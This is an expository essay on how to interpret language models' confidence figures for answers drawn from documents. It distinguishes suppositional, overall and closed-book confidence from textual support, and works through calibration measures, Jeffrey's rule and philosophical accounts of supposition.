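# Supposing and believing in language models' confidence reports

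## Confidence reports and answers drawn from a document

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models and give a confidence level for an answer when asked. Users often ask about a document. Suppose a user uploads a company's annual report and asks for last year's revenue, along with a confidence level. The model answers €412 million and gives its confidence as 95%.

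The user can take that 95% in two ways. It may be the chance that revenue was €412 million if the report is accurate, in which case the remaining 5% covers misreadings, such as taking a figure from the wrong column or year. Or it may be that chance with every source of error counted, including a mistake in the report, a later correction and a doctored file. The two are nearly the same for a user who already trusts the report, but they differ for a lender who suspects that the company has inflated its accounts. If the 95% is conditional on the report's accuracy, it contains no information about whether the accounts are inflated.

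An answer's *suppositional confidence* is its probability assuming the document is true, and its *overall confidence* is its probability given everything, including doubts about the document. When a language model answers from a text and attaches a number to the answer, the number might express either of these, or something else, such as how plainly the text states the answer. Whether the number reports a belief of any kind is a separate question.

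### How a passage reaches the model

A model's parameters hold what it learned in training and stay fixed once training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that the parameters therefore lack a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. The usual remedy is to put the missing text into the prompt with the question. Here, *passage* means any text supplied this way, whether a user pasted or uploaded it or a search tool fetched it.

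The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both the prompt and the trained parameters affect every token. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in answers from retrieved text, points out that the model's internal probabilities entangle these two sources. The output doesn't show how much of "€412 million" came from the report and how much from what the model had already learned.

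A single annual report may fit whole into the prompt, but a collection of thousands of documents does not, so a retrieval system has to select which passages to include. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named this combination of search and text generation, usually shortened to RAG. The system cuts the documents into chunks, often overlapping windows of a fixed length, then scores the chunks against the question and keeps the best few.

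Keyword methods, usually BM25, score a chunk by the terms it shares with the question. Dense methods try to match meaning. *RocketQA* (2020) describes a design in which one neural network turns every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, before any question arrives. A second network turns the question into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and fetches the chunks with the highest totals. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that such a retriever beat a strong BM25 system by 9 to 19 percentage points in accuracy over the top 20 passages. Many systems now run both methods and merge the rankings. Some then reorder the results, and in the newest designs the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

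All of these scores measure how well a chunk matches a question, not whether the chunk is true. Tang and colleagues describe keyword, dense and merged retrieval as finding "which units score highest against this query". *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether lemon cures cancer. A standard retriever may rank pages that mention lemon and cancer, including misinformation, above clinical evidence. By the same logic, a forged annual report with the right headings would score about as well as the genuine one.

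### How researchers obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt, since reused in later studies, requesting "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", with the probability written as a number between 0 and 1. This number is the model's *stated confidence*, which much of the literature calls verbalized confidence. They also tried having the model give its answer first and its probability in a second round, list up to four guesses with a probability for each, or choose a phrase such as "almost certain", which they converted into a number using a survey of 123 people. In every variant, the model generates its confidence as text, producing "95%" by the same process as an answer such as "€412 million".

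*Token confidence* is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, not from the model's own report. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If "€412 million" consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of the whole string is their product, 0.432. This product shrinks as an answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is correct, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, here the cube root of 0.432, or about 0.76. For models whose companies do not release token probabilities, Tian and colleagues drew ten answers to the same question and used the share that agreed with the most common one as the confidence score.

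A token probability measures how expected a string is after a particular stretch of text, which may differ from the chance that the answer is correct. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A document passage also comes before the answer, and a figure that appears in it is easy to predict, so token confidence can be high simply because the model is copying.

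### Credence and conditional probability

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and express it as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow regards rain and no rain as equally likely. Let A be the claim that the answer is correct and E the claim that what the passage states is true. Then P(A) is the overall confidence, and the *conditional* probability P(A | E), the probability of A given E, is the suppositional confidence.

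Counting makes the difference plain. Imagine 100 annual reports, with one question about revenue for each.

| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accurate | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Report inaccurate | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| All reports | 78 | 22 | 100 |

In the row of accurate reports, 76 of 80 answers are right, so P(A | E) is 95%. Across all 100 reports, 78 answers are right, so P(A) is 78%. (In two cases the report is inaccurate but the model still gives the true figure, perhaps because the figure was in its training data.) A model that gives 95% and a model that gives 78% could both be reporting correctly on the same answers. If half the reports were inaccurate and the success rate within each row stayed the same, the suppositional figure would stay at 95%, while the overall figure would drop to 52.5%.

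Textbooks define conditional probability as a ratio, P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), which in the table is 0.76 / 0.80. The ratio is undefined when P(E) is zero. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) studies how evidence in the prompt changes a model's confidence. To avoid this problem, it follows the philosopher Alan Hájek in treating conditional probability as basic rather than defining it by the ratio. Its example is a shark sighted in a freshwater lake. People can still reason from the sighting even if they had firmly ruled it out. This matters for passages because a passage may contradict something a model should treat as settled, and one can still ask what would follow if the passage were true.

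### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Confidence figures are useful only if they track how often the answers are right. A model is *calibrated* if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. As a hypothetical example, a model gives ten answers, five with a stated confidence of 90% and five with 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
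|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

The model is overconfident at both levels. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. In real data the confidence values vary more, so researchers sort the answers into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. An ECE of zero is perfect, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which anything above 0.25 counts as unsatisfactory.

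A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model had given 60% to all ten answers, six of which are right, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from the numbers which answers to check. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence makes this distinction. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A constant 60% would score 0.5, the same as chance.

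AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model had given 30% and 10% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its ECE would rise to 0.40. A study that reports only one of the two measures can therefore mislead.

It is unsettled which kind of confidence does better on these measures. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence in 2023 chat models was usually better calibrated than the frequencies of sampled answers, often with about half the ECE. Kim and Kang found that whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE could depend on where the token score was read. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set, the result reversed when they read the score from the original prompt instead of the bare question.

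### What a passage adds to the doubt

When a user asks a question without supplying a document, such as what year a bridge opened, a confidence figure can hardly be about anything except whether the answer is right. When the answer is drawn from a passage, the doubt could be about whether the model read the passage correctly or whether the passage itself is right. The passage may have been false from the start, gone out of date, or been forged to mislead.

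Liu and colleagues asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which planet an alien character in *The Simpsons* comes from, and gave it three passages. The genuine one named Rigel VII. The other two, which the researchers had generated, named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. The model noted the conflict, chose Omicron Persei 8 and put its confidence at 80%. Liu and colleagues treat this as overconfidence, and it is if the figure expresses overall confidence, because two of the passages gave different answers. But if the figure expresses how likely the answer is assuming the passage naming Omicron Persei 8 is true, 80% is if anything too low, because that passage states the answer outright. This second reading is an inference from their example, not a claim they make.

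The same model's average ECE was 0.093 when it received only the genuine passage. With two false passages added, it rose to between 0.445 and 0.525, depending on where the genuine passage stood in the prompt, while average confidence hardly changed. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o, a larger model, also fell steadily as the share of misleading passages grew, and that misinformation made wrong answers look more credible. However, *IRB* (2026) finds that when retrieval fails, frontier models often recognise that the passages are irrelevant and decline to answer, and that they tend to rely on their own knowledge over the passages when that knowledge is correct. This protection is weakest for documents like the annual report, because a false revenue figure is relevant to the question and the model may have no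 knowledge to check it against.

The prompts give the model little guidance on what to do with such doubts. In their plain prompt, Liu and colleagues introduce "some retrieved passages" and ask for a final answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%, but don't mention that a passage might be false. Kim and colleagues adapt Tian and colleagues' wording and ask for the probability that the guess is correct "based on the given evidence". A reader can take "based on" to mean "assuming that the evidence is true" or "giving the evidence whatever weight it deserves".

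Even a prompt with rules for bad passages can leave it unclear whether the confidence score should reflect the passage's reliability. Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that has the model fall back on its own knowledge if the relevant passages contradict each other. If exactly one passage suggests an answer, however, the model should answer from that passage and give the "corresponding confidence score". The rules count a passage as highly relevant whether or not the answer it suggests is correct, so the model isn't instructed to question a lone false passage. They also note that standard RAG design treats retrieved text as "the authoritative source of truth". A model that follows this convention has reason to ignore the passage's reliability when it reports its confidence, but the lender with the annual report needs a score that takes it into account.

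## Four things the number could mean

The lender who suspects inflated accounts wants to know how likely the €412 million figure is to be correct, allowing for the chance that the report is false. The model's 95% may be that probability, but it may also be the probability that the figure is correct if the report is true, the probability that it is correct without the report, or the probability that the report contains it. These four probabilities concern the same figure but answer different questions.

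### Four questions about one answer

*Suppositional confidence*, P(A | E), takes the passage's content as true. It answers the question "Suppose that everything in this report is true. How likely is it that revenue was €412 million?" In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to estimate how likely a statement is in a given context, using similar wording. One of their prompts gives a context C and an outcome O and requests the "best estimate of the conditional probability P(O|C)", with no instruction to consider whether C is true.

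*Overall confidence*, P(A), takes into account all the information the reader has, whether the reader is a person or a model. A prompt could ask for it this way: "Bearing in mind that the report may be wrong, how likely is it that revenue was €412 million?" *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) contains prompts that come close to this. They name a source, give its answer and ask, "What do you think now?" One version also tells the model to treat the source's reliability as the strength of the evidence and to revise its belief more for reliable sources. These prompts request a revised answer, not a probability, but a model can't follow that version without weighing the source's reliability.

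*Closed-book confidence*, written P₀(A), is how likely the model takes the answer to be when it has no passage. The subscript marks credences from before the passage arrived. The question is "How likely is it that the company's revenue last year was €412 million?", asked with the report removed from the prompt. Leaving the report in and asking the model to ignore it is less reliable, because text in the prompt affects every token the model writes. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact*, therefore used separate calls to the model to obtain probabilities from before and after a new piece of information. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, similarly measured token confidence by taking the words a model had written with the passages in the prompt and running the model over them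 again without the passages.

Closed-book confidence is often high. On a set of science questions, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 92.5% with no evidence and 98.6% with a text supporting the right answer. Questions this familiar are little help in working out what the number means, because most of the possible meanings would give a value close to 100%.

*Textual support* is how likely it is that the passage states or implies the answer, whether or not the answer is true. For example, "How likely is it that this report states or implies that revenue was €412 million?" asks about textual support. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a test for this. A statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to [the source], [the statement]." In their example,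 a text gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. It doesn't mention his age at the release, but a reader can work it out, so the statement that he was 25 passes. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures.

Textual support is easy to confuse with suppositional confidence, but a text can make an answer likely without implying it. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked people how likely one sentence was given another. Given "A man is singing into a microphone", they rated "A man performs a song" 95% likely, although the dataset's original label was neutral, meaning that the text neither implies the statement nor rules it out. Suppositional confidence is high here, while textual support is low. In the formal terms of *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025), the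 probability that evidence implies A need not equal the probability of A given that evidence. Because anything a true text implies is also true, a consistent reader who takes the text as true will be at least as confident in the answer as in the claim that the text implies it.

Each of the four can stand apart from the other three, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Passage and answer | Suppositional | Overall | Closed-book | Textual support |
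|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post, probably false, that the finance director has cleared her desk. Answer: she has resigned | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The annual report, somewhat doubtful. Answer: revenue was €412 million | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| An official gazette naming yesterday's new minister. Answer: that person is the minister | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| A reliable soup recipe. Answer: Paris is the capital of France | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

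In the finance director's case, suppositional confidence differs from each of the other three, because the post would make a resignation likely if it were true, but it doesn't mention one and is probably false. In the annual report's case, overall confidence is the one that differs, because the report makes the answer much more likely than it was before, but the reader doesn't fully trust the report. Closed-book confidence differs from the others in the gazette's case, and textual support does in the recipe's.

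### What "unconditional" means

Overall confidence is an *unconditional* probability, which can sound like a belief formed without evidence. In fact it rests on all the evidence. The reader of the annual report has seen the figures, knows who issued them and may remember last year's accounts, and all of this has shaped P(A). The word means only that no supposition is in force. The reader has learned that the report gives revenue as €412 million, but has not learned that the report is right, and does not pretend otherwise for the sake of the question. (Supposition comes in more than one kind, and here it means taking E to be true as things actually are.)

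Closed-book confidence is unconditional in the same sense as overall confidence, but it is based on different evidence. Suppositional confidence differs from overall confidence because the reader takes different things for granted.

A bet shows the practical difference. For a reader with the figures in the table, a ticket that pays €1 if revenue was €412 million and nothing otherwise has a fair price of €0.78. If the ticket also refunds its price when the report turns out to be false, the reader no longer risks anything on the report's accuracy, and the fair price rises to €0.95. A lender whose loan has no such refund should use the 0.78 figure.

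### From suppositional to overall confidence

The passage's content is either true or false, and the answer can be right in both cases. So

P(A) = P(A and E) + P(A and not E).

By the ratio definition of conditional probability, P(A and E) equals P(E) × P(A | E), and the other term splits up in the same way. Writing r for P(E), the probability that the passage is true, gives

overall confidence = r × P(A | E) + (1 − r) × P(A | not E).

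For the €412 million, we can use the proportions from the earlier count of 100 annual reports, which are 0.95 if the report is true, 0.10 if it is false, and r = 0.8. Overall confidence is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78, as in the count.

The suppositional figure minus the overall figure is (1 − r) × (P(A | E) − P(A | not E)), here 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. This gap disappears if the reader is certain of the passage, or if the answer doesn't depend on the passage, as with Paris and the recipe. An experiment can therefore be used to distinguish these two readings only if its passages are open to doubt and affect the answer.

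The value of r depends on how plausible the claim is as well as on the source's record. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If a claim it asserts was as likely true as false beforehand, r is 0.8. If the claim had a probability of only 0.1 beforehand, r is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

It also depends on how much of the passage E covers. A 200-page report almost certainly contains an error, so if E means that every line is true, r might be 0.1. But most such errors wouldn't involve revenue, so P(A | not E) would be much higher, about 0.76, and overall confidence would still be 0.78. For most purposes it is simpler to let E cover only the lines the answer depends on.

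### The assumption behind the formula, and Jeffrey's rule

So far, the formula only relates credences that a reader holds at one time, and any consistent set of credences satisfies it. The reader can use it to revise credences by taking P(A | E) and P(A | not E) from before they saw the passage. This assumes that the passage can change how likely E is, but not how likely the answer is if E is true or if E is false. In symbols, P(A | E) = P₀(A | E) and P(A | not E) = P₀(A | not E), where P₀ is the reader's credence before seeing the passage.

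The same calculation gives the closed-book figure of 0.14 for the annual report. Before seeing the report, the reader gave its revenue lines a probability of 0.05, so closed-book confidence was 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.14. Seeing the report raised the probability of those lines to 0.8, which raised confidence in the answer to 0.78. E must be the particular content of the lines, because a reader who had not yet opened the report could not have used "the report is accurate, whatever it contains" to judge €412 million.

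The assumption can fail. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the company will repay its loan, and the chance of repayment is 0.95 if revenue was €412 million and 0.60 if it was not. With r at 0.8, the formula gives 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88. But the company itself supplied the report, so if revenue was not €412 million, the company has submitted false accounts and is a worse risk than one that merely earned less. If that lowers 0.60 to 0.30, the overall figure falls to 0.82. The assumption fails here because the report changes the chance of repayment if revenue was not €412 million. It can also fail because of how a passage was selected.

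Under this assumption, the formula is *Jeffrey's rule*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 for learning from uncertain evidence. The older rule applies only when the evidence is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* says that under the older rule, the probability of E first rises to 1, and every other credence then moves to its old value conditional on E. This is the case r = 1 in the formula, where overall and suppositional confidence are equal.

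Evidence seldom makes a statement certain, as Jeffrey argues in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983). In an example he takes from the statisticians Diaconis and Zabell, a listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and knows only that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. At the first words, the listener's probability for Gielgud rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The listener can't describe the features of the voice that caused the shift, so there is no statement to treat as certain. A reader may likewise finish a document 80% sure of it without being able to list the reasons.

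Jeffrey then asks whether the man on the recording loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this likely if the man is Olivier (say 0.9) and unlikely if he is Gielgud (say 0.1), though Jeffrey gives no figures for these. The probability was 0.5 before the listener heard the recording and is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 after. The voice gives no evidence about either man's love life, so the conditional probabilities stay the same and only the weights on the two men change. Jeffrey calls this condition *rigidity* and shows that his rule is correct exactly when it holds.

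Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, says that before using the rule, a person must assign new probabilities to the possibilities the evidence bears on and judge that the old conditional probabilities still hold. There can be more than two such possibilities. A reader might think the annual report is accurate with probability 0.80, out of date with probability 0.15 and forged with probability 0.05, and give the €412 million figure a probability of 0.95, 0.12 and 0.04 in those cases. The figure's overall probability is then 0.76 + 0.018 + 0.002 = 0.78, as before.

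*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) confirms that, given rigidity, Jeffrey's rule is an instance of the law of total probability, which the derivation above uses. It adds that the standard version relies on classical logic, in which E and "not E" cover every possibility and never overlap.

Philosophers have defended the rule by arguing that someone who satisfies rigidity but revises in another way can be led into a series of bets that is sure to lose. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, replies that the rule is not always safe even under rigidity, because some sequences of uncertain observations predictably lead to wrong conclusions even though none of the observations is misleading. This matters more for a reader who revises repeatedly than for one judging a single passage.

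### A similar formula that divides the cases differently

Fadeeva and colleagues use a formula of the same shape to detect false claims in answers drawn from retrieved text. But they divide the cases by whether the passages imply the claim, not by whether the passages are true:

P(claim true) = P(implied) × P(true | implied) + P(not implied) × P(true | not implied).

The weight in this formula is textual support, which they estimate with AlignScore, a program that scores how well a claim agrees with a text. For claims in long answers, they estimate P(true | implied) from token confidence with the passages in the prompt, and P(true | not implied) from token confidence without them. This suits their purpose because a model may add a correct fact that the passages lack, which many earlier detectors would have marked as an error.

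The method is less suited to the lender. If the model copies €412 million from a forged report, textual support is close to 1, so the score depends almost entirely on token confidence with the forgery in context, which copying tends to raise. Fadeeva and colleagues adjust their scores using claims they have checked against the facts, and they fit the adjustment for implied claims separately. If some passages in that sample are false, the adjustment slightly lowers confidence in every implied claim, but it can't lower confidence in claims from one particular report.

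### When a changed prompt is not a condition

Adding a passage E to a prompt usually changes the number that a model gives for a claim A. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) warn against assuming that the new number is the conditional probability P(A | E). Their method helps a model choose informative questions to ask a user, so they need to know how its beliefs change with each reply. They write p(a|b) only for a conditional probability that comes from a *joint distribution*, a single assignment of probabilities to every combination of a and b. For a figure that merely depends on b in some way, they write p(a; b).

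The two differ because conditional probabilities have to be consistent with each other. For any claims A and B, P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) both equal P(A and B). Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that the company made a profit and, with that profit stated in the prompt, 0.8 that it paid a bonus. The product is 0.40. Asked in the opposite order, the model gives 0.6 for the bonus and, with the bonus stated in the prompt, 0.9 for the profit, so the product is 0.54. Both products should equal the probability of a profit and a bonus together, so the four numbers can't all come from one set of credences. Choudhury and colleagues note that language models in general give results that depend on which item comes first.

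They also tested updating a model through the prompt alone, using the game of 20 Questions, in which a model asks questions to identify an animal, a celebrity or an object. The researchers listed the earlier questions and answers in the prompt and had the model propose candidates. Models regularly proposed candidates that the answers had already ruled out. GPT-4o identified 25% of the animals with these raw proposals and 93% when the method removed the incompatible candidates. The raw version did worse in all 18 combinations of model and category. The full method also encourages more varied proposals, so the removal step may not account for the whole difference. All six models date from 2024. Still, the experiment shows that information in a prompt can change a model's output without the model taking proper account of it.

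The same caution applies to the annual report. If stated confidence goes from 14% without the report to 95% with it, the report has had an effect, but the 95% need not be P(A | E), or any other coherent probability. A researcher can use the mixture formula to check for coherence by keeping the report in the prompt and asking, in separate calls, for r, for the answer's probability if the report is true, for its probability if the report is false, and for its overall probability. Replies of 0.8, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.78 satisfy the formula. If the last reply were 0.93, either the model's credences would be inconsistent or at least one reply would not answer the question asked. This check doesn't depend on rigidity, because all four questions concern the same moment.

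### What each reading predicts

You can rarely tell from a single number which reading is right, but the readings differ in how the number should change when one thing in the prompt changes. In the table, the answer stays the same, and the starting prompt includes a passage that supports it.

| What changes | Suppositional | Overall | Closed-book | Textual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source becomes less reliable | No change | Falls towards the closed-book figure | No change | No change |
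| The evidence in the passage becomes stronger | Rises | Rises by less | No change | Rises only if the text comes closer to implying the answer |
| The passage denies what it had asserted | Drops from high to low, whatever the source | Drops below the closed-book figure, further for a better source | No change | Drops to near zero |
| A second passage contradicts the first | Undefined for both together | Moves back towards the closed-book figure | No change | Each passage still supports its own answer |

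Changing only the source's reliability is the most direct way to separate overall from suppositional confidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) keeps a question and a false claim fixed and varies only the percentage of earlier questions that the source got right. Kim and colleagues instead generated separate texts for a reputable source and an anonymous one, so a difference in confidence could come from the source or from something else in the writing.

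Where the warning about the source appears also matters. Jhang introduces the same sentence either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". If a model is reporting overall confidence, its number should change less when the sentence is hearsay. But the number might also change less if the model is reporting suppositional confidence and takes the prompt literally. "Someone said that revenue rose" is true as long as someone said it, so supposing it true doesn't require supposing that revenue rose. A cleaner test would leave the passage as a plain assertion and describe its source separately.

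A number that stays the same when reliability changes could still be suppositional confidence, closed-book confidence or textual support. Making the evidence stronger helps distinguish them. Suppose a new version of the report's revenue lines raises suppositional confidence, P(A | E), from 0.60 to 0.95, while r stays at 0.8 and P(A | not E) at 0.10. Overall confidence then rises from 0.50 to 0.78. Closed-book confidence doesn't change, and textual support may not either if both versions only hint at the answer.

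Suppose a reader has no idea whether a company made a profit, and a source that is right 80% of the time either asserts or denies that it did. The reader's overall confidence in a profit is 0.8 after the assertion and 0.2 after the denial. Suppositional confidence is 1 after the assertion and 0 after the denial, and would be the same if the source were right 60% of the time. Textual support is also 1 and 0, so a plain assertion and its denial can't distinguish it from suppositional confidence.

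Suppose one source asserts the profit and another denies it. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they cancel out and overall confidence returns to 0.5. If the source of the denial is right only 60% of the time, overall confidence in a profit is about 0.73. Suppositional confidence given both statements, P(A | E and not E), is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by the probability of a contradiction, which is zero. Treating conditional probability as basic, as Kim and colleagues do, doesn't help, because there is no possible situation in which the company both made a profit and didn't.

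A model that receives contradictory passages and still gives a number therefore can't be supposing both. It may have supposed one and ignored the other, supposed only what they agree on, or weighed them against each other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose one of three conflicting planets and gave 80%, but we can't tell from the number alone which of these it had done.

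## What supposing is

P(A | E) is a reader's confidence in an answer when supposing that the passage is true, so its meaning depends on what supposing involves. Philosophers usually begin their accounts of supposing with a footnote that the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 in *General Propositions and Causality*.

### Ramsey's test

Ramsey imagines two people arguing about "If p, will q?" when neither knows whether p is true. They are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis, and in doing so they fix their degrees of belief in q given p. If p turns out to be false, those degrees of belief are void, much as a bet is off when its condition fails. For someone certain that p is false, the question can only be about what follows from "certain laws or hypotheses".

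This became the *Ramsey test* for statements of the form "if p, then q". You temporarily add p to your beliefs, change the others as little as possible, and then judge q. Sisti compares several versions of the test in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual*. Ernest Adams equated the probability of such a statement with the conditional probability of q given p. Peter Gärdenfors applied the test to outright acceptance, so that a person accepts "if p, then q" when the smallest change that makes them accept p also makes them accept q.

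Sisti argues that these versions neglect the end of the footnote, where Ramsey allows for suppositions that a person already believes false. In a related note, Ramsey explains such cases by a general rule together with background facts that the speaker leaves unstated. For example, someone might wonder what they would have done yesterday if there hadn't been a meeting. They might conclude that they would have gone for a walk if they hold fixed that the secretary sends no needless notices, but that they wouldn't have if they hold fixed that they received a notice of a meeting. Ramsey accepts both conclusions, because the result of a supposition depends on which facts one keeps.

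Where p is in doubt, the test leads to the ratio formula, which put P(A | E) at 95% for the annual report. David Lewis proved in 1976 that no claim has a probability that always equals P(A | E), so that 95% shouldn't be read as confidence in a further claim, "if E, then A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a simpler argument for Lewis's result. Suppose there were such a claim, C. If C is true whenever "E and not A" is false, then C is true whenever E is false, so C must be at least as likely as not-E. Someone who is 90% sure that Sue won't be offered a job would then have to be at least 90% confident in C, but they can think it only 10% likely that she will decline if she gets the offer. If C can instead be false even when "E and not A" is false, then someone who has ruled out only "E and not A" could still doubt C, although their P(A | E) is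 1.

A suppositional figure of 95% for the €412 million involves two statements, one that the reader supposes and one that the reader judges, so it is not 95% confidence in any single statement.

### Two ways of supposing

In 1970, Adams pointed out that most people accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have". Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, explain the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of supposing. In *indicative* supposing, one considers what is true if a claim E is true, and the answer should match what one would expect on learning E. In *subjunctive* supposing, one considers what would be true if E were made true, as if by a "local miracle", whether or not anybody noticed.

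The standard rule for indicative supposing is *conditionalization*. It removes every possibility in which E is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1, keeping their ratios the same. This gives the ratio formula for P(A | E). The standard rule for subjunctive supposing is *imaging*, which Lewis introduced in 1976. Possibilities in which E is true keep their probability, and the probability of each possibility in which E is false moves to the most similar possibility in which E is true.

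Suppose a reader has the credences in the second column of this table. The figures are invented.

| What happened | Credence now | Supposing that Oswald didn't | Supposing that Oswald hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald shot Kennedy, with no backup | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Oswald shot Kennedy, with a backup ready | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else shot Kennedy | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Nobody shot Kennedy | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

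Conditionalization removes the first two rows, leaving only "someone else", whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.05 / 0.05 = 1. Imaging moves the probability of each of those rows to the most similar possibility in which Oswald didn't shoot. If he had no backup, Kennedy leaves Dallas unharmed in that possibility, so 0.90 moves there. If a backup was ready, the backup fires, so 0.05 moves to "someone else", raising its probability from 0.05 to 0.10.

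The last row shows that imaging can move probability to something the reader is sure did not happen. Conditionalization can't raise a credence of zero, because it only scales up what is already there. Lewis regarded both changes as minimal in their own way, because imaging moves no probability further than it has to and conditionalization keeps the relative likelihoods of the remaining possibilities the same.

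### Supposing what one has ruled out

A reader who gives probability 1 to "Oswald acted alone" gives zero to "Oswald didn't do it", so the ratio formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Yet this reader will still agree that if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did. In *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, Arló Costa accounts for this by taking conditional probability as basic and separating expectations from certainties. Both have probability 1, but only certainties keep that probability under every supposition. The reader expects that Oswald acted alone and is certain that somebody killed Kennedy.

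Such a reader can suppose in the indicative that Oswald didn't do it, but not that nobody did. People show this when they finish the sentence with an absurdity, as in "If nobody killed Kennedy, then I am the Pope". In the subjunctive, they can sensibly say that if nobody had killed Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson wouldn't have become president. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the indicative further, saying that people have no use for an indicative "if" once they think they know that what follows it is false, although they can pretend to leave the matter open for the sake of a conversation.

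### Supposing with yes-or-no beliefs

People often suppose without using numbers and simply accept or reject a claim. Two theories describe how these yes-or-no beliefs should change: AGM (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) and KM (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992). Under AGM's distinctive rule, *Preservation*, supposing something compatible with your beliefs should leave all those beliefs in place. KM instead takes each possibility that your beliefs leave open, changes it separately, and keeps what the results have in common.

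Eva and colleagues illustrate the difference with Philippa, who looks into a dim room. She knows it contains a book and a magazine, one on the table and the other on the floor, but can't tell which is where. If she supposes that the book is on the floor, she should conclude that the magazine is on the table, which is the AGM result. If she supposes that the book *were* on the floor, she should conclude nothing about the magazine, which is the KM result, because a miracle that moved the book wouldn't move the magazine.

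Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested that conditionalization is the numerical version of AGM, and imaging is the numerical version of KM. To check this, Eva and colleagues assume that a person believes whatever they give a credence of at least t, where t is above 0.5. They prove that conditionalization obeys every AGM rule if the person's beliefs are consistent and include all their logical consequences, and if t is no higher than about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Imaging obeys every KM rule at any such threshold, provided the beliefs also include everything that follows from them by reasoning with subjunctive conditionals. No such conditions make conditionalization obey every KM rule, or imaging obey every AGM rule.

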